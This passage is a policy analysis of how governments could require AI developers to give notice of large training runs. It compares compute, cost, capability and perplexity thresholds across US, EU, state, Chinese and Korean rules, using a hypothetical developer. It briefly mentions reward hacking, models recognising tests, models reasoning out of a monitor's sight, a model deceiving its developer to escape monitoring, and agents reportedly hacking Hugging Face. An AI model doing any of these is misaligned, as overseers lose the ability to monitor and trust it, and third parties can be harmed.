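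Whether a moving threshold makes sense depends on which dangers the rule is meant to address. The computation used in leading runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year, and at that pace a model that was once the largest would drop below the threshold after about a year and a half. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon when it was new, it still can. A moving threshold makes more sense if the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, which are most likely to appear in the largest runs.

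The two kinds of threshold can be used together. A fixed threshold of 10^25 could determine who files a notice, and officials could use the notices to calculate a moving threshold for choosing which models to examine first. Larkfield would then know from its own plans whether it had to report, and the agency's most expensive work would not grow every time chips became cheaper.

### Revenue, spending and cost

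Other possible triggers differ in how much Larkfield can know about them before training starts:

| Trigger | What Larkfield knows beforehand |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount of computation | Its planned total, which later training may raise |
| Share of the largest run | Its planned total, and the threshold if officials have published it |
| Cost of the computation | Its budget, at current prices |
| Company revenue and spending | Its position, from its accounts |
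| Tested capability | Only a forecast, and a poor one for specific abilities |
| Perplexity | A forecast from smaller runs |

The FRONTIER Act sorts AI developers into tiers by training computation and company size. In the July text, a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below, and that the heavier duties, such as retaining a licensed outside verifier, apply only at the top.

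These numbers could still change. Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The text had not appeared ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) said the revision would mainly let stronger state laws survive. At that point, the July version was still the latest to set out the tiers in full.

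Obernolte and Trahan had already changed these tests once. For companies that had trained a frontier model, their June draft used a single test of $500 million in annual revenue, which would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The July version would cover some companies that spend heavily but have only begun to sell anything. It would still miss a company that had spent $3 billion of its investors' money and had no product, because a large developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Anthropic's June proposal required a company to pass only one of its two tests, so that company would have qualified on spending alone. The difference matters a good deal for a notice duty because a company with no customers can train a very capable model and use it internally.

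Company size is easy to establish in advance, but it does not show which of a company's runs should be reported. Larkfield may train hundreds of small models in a year, and officials have no use for a notice about each of them. Size works better as an additional condition that spares small companies the more expensive duties. This condition is hardly necessary for an inexpensive notice, because any company that can pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP can also pay to file one.

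A bill can also set its threshold in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down certain systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour for Wren's chips, this is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price of computation halved, the threshold would rise to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, even as better algorithms made each operation more productive. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That revenue condition may be reasonable for a shutdown rule, but a model cannot meet it before being trained.

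### Tested capability

Under President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on a classified test of hacking ability. A capability test addresses the real concern more directly than a count of operations does, because it can identify a small model with a dangerous skill and exclude a large harmless one. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold.

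But Larkfield could not use such a test to decide whether to file before training, because Wren would not exist yet. Even a good forecast of Wren's hacking ability would not help Larkfield if the passing score were secret. A developer can test smaller trial models for dangerous abilities, but those tests would miss an ability that appears suddenly at a larger scale. Capability is therefore a sensible trigger for a review or for conditions on release, but computation is the better trigger for an early notice.

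### Perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which falls somewhere between the two. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. For each token in a test document, the model gives some probability, p, to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the document, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

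Pachocki had a more ambitious use for the measure than notification. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Congress may also have a use for such measures, because the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and observe limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

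Loss is attractive as a reporting threshold mainly because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. If Larkfield finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, its FLOP total drops by 90 percent but its loss stays the same. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who makes this point in favour of perplexity, saying that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Larkfield could also predict Wren's loss fairly well from smaller runs, though it could not measure the result until pretraining was over.

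Comparing companies is difficult, however. thezvi notes that scores depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 50. One tokenizer divides the sentence into 25 tokens, giving a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4. The other divides it into 20 tokens, giving a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of about 12.2. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would correct for the tokenizer, since both models would then score 0.5. But a company that had trained on text very similar to the test document would still have an advantage. To prevent this, a regulator would need a private collection of documents that no developer had seen, and would have to keep replacing it.

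Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. IT之家 gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
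|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. thezvi draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, where pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so loss may be more informative about current models than about those of 2024 and 2025, but it would still be a mistake to rely on it alone.

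Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it has consequences. A developer could, for example, choose training data that made its model slightly worse at predicting the regulator's documents but no worse at writing code. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. As partial evidence, Kaplan pointed to Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fell as the pretrained models became larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, models have also become better at recognising tests, which could explain part of the drop.

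OpenAI's argument also has some force. Kaplan concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out where a monitor could read it. Loss might therefore be a useful sign of how hard a model will be to supervise, even when it is a poor measure of the model's capability.

Developers would have much less reason to game a measure or change their training methods if they only had to file a form. Even so, loss would be more useful as an entry on that form than as the reason for filing it. Larkfield could report its planned FLOP and predicted loss before training, and the measured loss when pretraining ended. If the measured loss was much lower than the plan implied, officials would have a reason to ask whether Larkfield had found a more efficient method, which they couldn't have learned from the FLOP total.

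## What a notice contains and when it is due

A threshold determines which runs Larkfield must report, but not when the notice is due or what it must contain. Two governments have worked out those details. The United States sent companies one compulsory survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent quarterly system, which never began. The European Union's notification duty has applied since August 2025. The American design would have collected much more information. The European notice can be a few lines long, but the notice period may begin as soon as a company knows that a planned run will cross the threshold.

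### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

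- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held each model's parameters, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which specialists attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government wrote guidance on red-team tests, companies were to report any they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself. A company that had not run any of these tests did not have to report anything under this clause.

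The second group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. If Larkfield rented its chips, the cloud company would report the cluster and Larkfield would report the run, and officials could compare the two reports.

The order set interim thresholds for both groups. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so the lower threshold could apply to university laboratories that would never reach the general one. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 101,000 of the chips in the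 Wren example. Larkfield has 20,000, and Wren is also below the threshold for models, so the order would not have required anyone to notify the American government about either.

A foreign company could also train a model remotely on American chips. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose another rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines for a large training run.

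### The quarterly system that Commerce proposed

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent version of these reports in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company included universities and foreign branches, so if Larkfield were American, it would have had to report a run in a Norwegian data centre.

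Larkfield would have had to email the bureau every quarter in which it was conducting a run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The deadlines were the 15th of January, April, July and October. An email on 15 April, for example, would list everything planned until 15 October.

The first email only had to identify the activity. The bureau would then send questions about the training, the security of the parameters, the results of red-team tests and anything else that bore on safety or national security. Larkfield would have 30 calendar days to answer, and 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answers. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up question, and could ask for longer. The bureau set no deadline for itself, so if officials took two months to send the first questions, a run could be over before Larkfield had to answer them.

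Once a company had reported, it had to report again or confirm that it had nothing to report for each of the next seven quarters. This is tedious, but without it, officials who received no email from Larkfield would have to guess whether it had stopped training large models or stopped complying.

The bureau also changed the order's cluster test, dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre and raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Larkfield could not have avoided reporting under this test by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by a very fast link, but the rule would no longer have covered a cluster with slower links.

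Another change may have been accidental. The order's threshold applied to the total computation behind a model, while the proposed rule applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. If Larkfield pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then used 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but Larkfield could have argued that it had conducted two runs, both below the threshold. The proposed rule defined training to include fine-tuning, but did not explicitly require companies to add the stages together. It also left biological models to a separate survey.

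The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter. The quarterly figure is roughly two weeks' work for one person, which is very little for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. The bureau also observed that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so the earliest reports would mostly have described plans.

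Because the bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, it justified its questions by the needs of military suppliers. It wanted to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, whether the models would work reliably in military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. These purposes are narrower than public safety but led to much the same questions.

The bureau asked the public to comment on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a stronger rule. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed fuller quarterly reports on red-team tests and safety practices, a registry of chips to track large clusters, and a confidential channel for employees to report concerns. The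 channel addresses a weakness, because the bureau would otherwise have depended on Larkfield's own account of its plans.

### The 2024 survey and the end of the American duty

The bureau had already used its powers once, on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. This was two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register, the survey collected the information that section 4.2(a) of the order called for, so it would have covered training plans, security, parameters and test results.

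The public knows from the bureau's account that a survey took place and roughly what it was about, but not how many replies it received or what officials learned. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from disclosing such replies unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as part of an order cancelling many of his predecessor's orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect reports and left the proposed rule without its main purpose. It is unclear what happened to the survey answers. The revocation did not affect section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a similar survey.

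No federal rule currently requires an American developer to announce a training run. Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, describes a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".

### When the European duty begins

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission's *Article 52* page has the current text.

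The second part of that phrase determines whether the Commission hears about Wren before training. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasons that companies should estimate a large run's total computation before pretraining, since they have already planned the run and reserved the chips by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the company must track its actual and expected computation and notify the Commission once it is clear that the total will cross the threshold.

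The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 52 means, but the Act's own explanatory text supports them well. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the passage, which makes the same point about planning. A company that had reserved the chips for 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would struggle to argue that it did not know it would pass 10^25, though one that had planned 1.05 × 10^25 would have a better case.

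The Commission accepts any estimation method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a model estimated just below the threshold may exceed it. Larkfield's smaller model, Finch, needs an estimated 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, but the real figure could be as high as 1.05 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning would also take Finch over the threshold. If Larkfield has planned that stage from the beginning, it should include the stage in its first estimate and notify the Commission before pretraining. If it adds the stage later, the two weeks start when it becomes foreseeable that Finch will cross the threshold.

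The notice is short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it, including any approximations. Larkfield could meet this requirement by emailing "2.7 × 10^25 FLOP" and the formula to the AI Office's dedicated address. It would not have to include a start date, a location, its security measures or its plans for testing. Companies have separate duties to evaluate models in the systemic-risk category, protect them and report serious incidents, and the AI Office encourages companies to cooperate informally during training.

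The duty applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. But the Act defines a provider partly by whether it offers a model on the market, so Larkfield could argue that it owes no notice for a model it intends only for its own researchers. This gap is significant if internal use is as dangerous as Anthropic believes.

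### Contesting the classification

Larkfield can submit arguments with its notice that Wren does not belong in the systemic-risk category, but it bears the burden of proof. The simplest argument is that Wren will not be among the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so a model trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP might have a reasonable case once the leading models are well beyond it. The Commission considers actual or forecast test scores and how far the computation exceeds the threshold.

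Before pretraining, Larkfield has only forecasts, so an objection filed with the earliest possible notice rests on the weakest evidence. The Commission strongly advises companies that object to provide more detail, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, and expected use of tools. Oddly, officials may therefore learn much more about a model if its developer objects to the category than if the developer accepts it.

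Larkfield cannot win by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses risks, which the company must keep assessing and controlling. This seems sensible, since a company could otherwise rely on untested safeguards to escape the duty to test them.

Filing an objection does not suspend any of Larkfield's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the objection, it must first send Larkfield a draft decision and let it respond, and it must give reasons for its final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. If the Commission agrees with Larkfield, the extra duties end on the day Larkfield hears of the decision, but Larkfield must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also place a model in the category on its own initiative, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. The developer can ask for a reassessment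 after six months if it has new reasons.

### Publication and enforcement in Europe

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor any company's notice appears to be public. The Commission confirms that the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 and discussed compliance with them, but does not give the number of notices.

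Some of the delay may be justified. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a list published now could be incomplete. Listing a model before its release would also reveal that it exists. But the Commission could still list newer models that are already on sale. On the day enforcement began, it did publish a different list, naming more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

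For the first year, companies had to notify but faced no fine if they did not. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an AI Office official's complaint that larger developers were hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming. This suggests that some companies were waiting for enforcement to begin, but the official was talking about compliance in general, so it does not show that anyone failed to notify.

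Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also fine developers for breaches that include failing to notify, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement that has come from leaving Europe's privacy law to national regulators.

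The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. None of the reported requests concerned a missing notice.

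### One training run under different deadlines

Suppose Larkfield plans a third model, Heron, which needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining. Larkfield's new cluster sustains 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which takes about 101,000 of the same chips running at 40 percent of peak speed. That puts the cluster right at the size that would have counted under the American rules.

The cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. It reaches 10^26 after 28.9 days and finishes after 34.7. Larkfield settles its plans and makes its estimate on 1 March, and starts pretraining on 1 June. The latest date for its notice depends on the rule:

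| Rule | Notice due | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the estimate (the Commission's guidelines) | 15 March | 78 days before the start |
| Next quarterly date (the Commerce proposal) | 15 April | 47 days before the start |
| Two weeks after passing 10^25 FLOP | 17 June | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP done, almost half |
| Two weeks after passing 10^26 FLOP | 13 July | Finished eight days earlier |

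The computation already done when a notice arrives after a crossing is

C = T + r × d

where T is the threshold, r the cluster's speed and d the time allowed for filing. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two weeks to file, T contributes 1 × 10^25 and r × d contributes 4.8 × 10^25. Most of the lateness therefore comes from the filing period. If a legislator halved the threshold, the notice would still arrive at about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the legislator instead cut the filing period to two days, it would arrive at 1.7 × 10^25.

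Faster hardware makes this problem worse. A cluster ten times as fast would pass 10^25 FLOP in seven hours and finish Heron in three and a half days, long before a two-week filing period ran out.

Both plan-based designs have loopholes. The Commission tells companies to make their estimate before pretraining but does not say how long before. If Larkfield waited until 31 May to make its estimate, the two-week deadline would fall on 14 June, by which time the cluster would have done 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The words "without delay" should prevent this, but Larkfield could dispute what they require.

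Under the quarterly system, a whole pretraining run could finish before the first report on it was due. If Larkfield decided on 16 April to train Heron and started on 20 April, pretraining would end on 25 May and the first report would be due on 15 July. This schedule is unlikely for a company that still has to find 100,000 chips, but less unlikely for one that already owns them and has just finished another run.

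Notice based on plans also has drawbacks. Companies change their minds, so officials will receive notices about models that nobody trains. And it is harder to prove when Larkfield decided to train Heron than when its cluster passed 10^25 FLOP, because chip use leaves a record. A law could deal with both problems by requiring two filings. The first would be due within two weeks of reserving the chips and before pretraining starts. The second would be a short confirmation within two days of passing the threshold.

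### What a useful notice contains

A number alone gives officials little to act on. For Heron, a more useful notice might look like this:

| Item | What Larkfield would file | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with the calculation | Decide which runs to look at first, and compare the figure with the chips' hours of use |
| Dates | Pretraining from 1 June to 5 July, release no earlier than October | Reserve testers, and notice if the schedule changes |
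| Site | The data centre and the company that operates it | Ask the operator to confirm the run, and know where to inspect |
| Security | Who can copy the parameters, and when outsiders last tested the defences | Decide whether to inspect before there is a model to steal |
| Planned tests | Which dangers, when, and who will do the testing | Spot a missing test, or offer one that uses classified information |
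| Responsible person | A named executive with a telephone number that someone always answers | Get an answer in an emergency, and hold someone accountable for errors |

The European notice covers only the size of the run. The proposed American questions would have covered training plans, security and test results, and the separate cluster reports would have given the location. Neither design includes the name of an executive whom officials could call if they learned on a Saturday night that someone was copying Heron's parameters, when an email address for the legal department would be of little use.

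The entry for size should also include total and active parameter counts, predicted loss, and the name of any model whose outputs Larkfield used for training. Officials do not need the source code or the exact mixture of training data, because neither would help them schedule a test or an inspection.

Site and security are the most sensitive entries, especially together, because a thief who had both would know where to go and what to expect. Email is a poor way to send them, even though both governments chose it for the first notice. Larkfield could instead adapt the two-step American procedure by emailing the size, the dates and the name of the responsible executive, then providing the rest through a secure system or showing it to inspectors on its own premises. The law would have to give the agency a deadline for asking for the rest, perhaps ten days, so that the second step happened before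 pretraining.

The questions about security and testing should be factual. For example, "Which outside firm last tested your defences, and when?" has a definite answer that an official can check. Asking whether the defences are adequate invites reassurance, and is also closer to the kind of compelled opinion that American courts have struck down. Larkfield can likewise list the tests it has planned without having to predict whether Heron will be dangerous.

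A notice filed in March may be wrong by June, so the law should specify which changes require a new one. Reasonable triggers would be a theft, a change of site, a move of more than two weeks in the start date, or a change of more than 30 percent in the planned computation, which matches the Commission's margin for error. When pretraining ends, Larkfield should also report the computation it actually used and the measured loss, so that after a few runs officials would know how far to trust its next estimate.

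## Laws and bills that require reports at other moments

No American law requires a notice like the one Larkfield would file for Heron. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have instead required reports when a company releases a model, when it assesses the danger of using one internally, and when something goes seriously wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are general plans for managing risk. A framework covers a company's models as a group, so officials could read Larkfield's and not learn that Heron was in training.

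### Release reports and confidential summaries in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm summary *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under the statute (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), Larkfield becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. For Heron, that would happen when pretraining begins on 1 June, but Larkfield would not have to tell anyone. Wren, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall outside the law.

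Larkfield would have to publish a report on Heron before or when it released the model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Larkfield could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely could.

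The duty applies only when Larkfield makes Heron available to outsiders other than those who are mainly developing or evaluating the model. Larkfield's own staff could use Heron for a year without a public report.

California separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law does not prescribe the summary's contents, so Larkfield could probably cover several models on one page and leave out their training dates.

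An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments removed internal models from the public disclosure requirements, required the confidential summaries instead, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The enacted text justifies the secrecy by stating that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It also states, without offering evidence, that public trust in AI would benefit significantly from access to information about what frontier models can do. A summary that the public never sees can contribute to that trust only indirectly, if at all.

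New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law on release reports and internal use but gives the state more control over the summaries. A company that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, which California's law expressly allows only for incident reports and reports from employees.

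New York also requires a large developer to register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must file a statement of its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but it does not need the office's approval, as it would for a licence. Larkfield would renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details changed, so it could begin and finish several runs on one filing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

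The same office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. It might use this power to require notice of training runs. A company could argue that legislators intended a narrower power, since the examples they gave are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks.

Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act requires a similar company statement, renewed annually. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in 2028. Larkfield would pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and check whether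 Larkfield had followed the rules on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. Larkfield would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor could therefore discover that Larkfield had carried out a risk assessment on Heron but had not sent Illinois a summary. Because audits happen only once a year, the discovery might come many months later.

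New York and Illinois require companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. In all three states, a company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

But the definition is narrow. If thieves copied Heron's parameters, Larkfield would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one has been hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A similar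 attack would not qualify unless it involved that kind of deception, injured someone or did catastrophic harm. None of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Officials may therefore receive very few mandatory incident reports.

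None of the three statutes lets officials halt a model because it is dangerous. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

### China and South Korea

China's main reporting duty applies when a company launches a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so the system works much like licensing. The authorities publish the names of services that have completed the process.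 They can also order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

The Chinese assessment mostly concerns what a service might output, including prohibited political content, and has no compute threshold. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If Larkfield were in China, it could train Heron and use it in its own laboratories without making this filing.

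Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a very large AI system, prepare for accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act's implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and adds tests of how advanced and how dangerous the system is. Officials therefore learn how a company manages its risks, but they do not receive a notice before each training run.

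The Act defines a developer as a business that develops AI and provides it to others, so, as in Europe, a company could argue that a purely internal model is exempt. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

| Law | Trigger | Moment | Recipient | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | Before or at release | The public | The report, with any redactions |
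| California, New York, Illinois | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule | The state's designated office | Nothing |
| California | Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals in a yearly report to legislators |
| New York, Illinois | Critical safety incident | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief | The designated office, and in Illinois also the attorney general | Anonymised totals in a yearly report to legislators |
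| New York, Illinois | A large developer's work on frontier models in the state | From 1 January 2027, then at renewal | The designated office | A list of companies that have filed |
| Illinois | Yearly audit | From 2028 | The designated office and the attorney general | A summary and a redacted report |
| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Before launch, in practice | Cyberspace Administration | Names of registered services |
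| South Korea's AI Basic Act | System above 10^26 operations that meets further tests | On a schedule the ministry sets | Ministry of Science and ICT | No publication required |

### The federal proposals

The federal bills of late 2026 go further than the state laws, mainly because they would let the government stop a model. Hashim and colleagues compare a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to report the start of a training run under any of the three.

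Under the July version of the **FRONTIER Act**, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the largest developers would have the heaviest duties. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, notes that this version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

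The revised bill would keep the power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill seems to depend heavily on a verifier examining the model early enough for officials to learn of a danger before release.

Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would set up licensing for the release of advanced models, which independent organisations would evaluate. The government would therefore learn of each model before it was released and could block the release. If approval is tied to release, as the comparison describes, Larkfield could use Heron internally without approval.

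The **SAFE AI Act** is a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

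Evaluators working at Larkfield would probably notice a run as large as Heron before it finished. The draft comes closest to making a separate notice unnecessary, but only if the evaluators report what they see and know which planned runs to ask about.

The bill would also take effect slowly. The secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have few reliable ways of knowing when to use that power. A simple notice duty could start much sooner, because companies can file a form before the government has hired any evaluators.

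Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts. Outside evaluators would register with the department and examine companies periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so an evaluator who found the risk six weeks before finishing could still meet the deadline.

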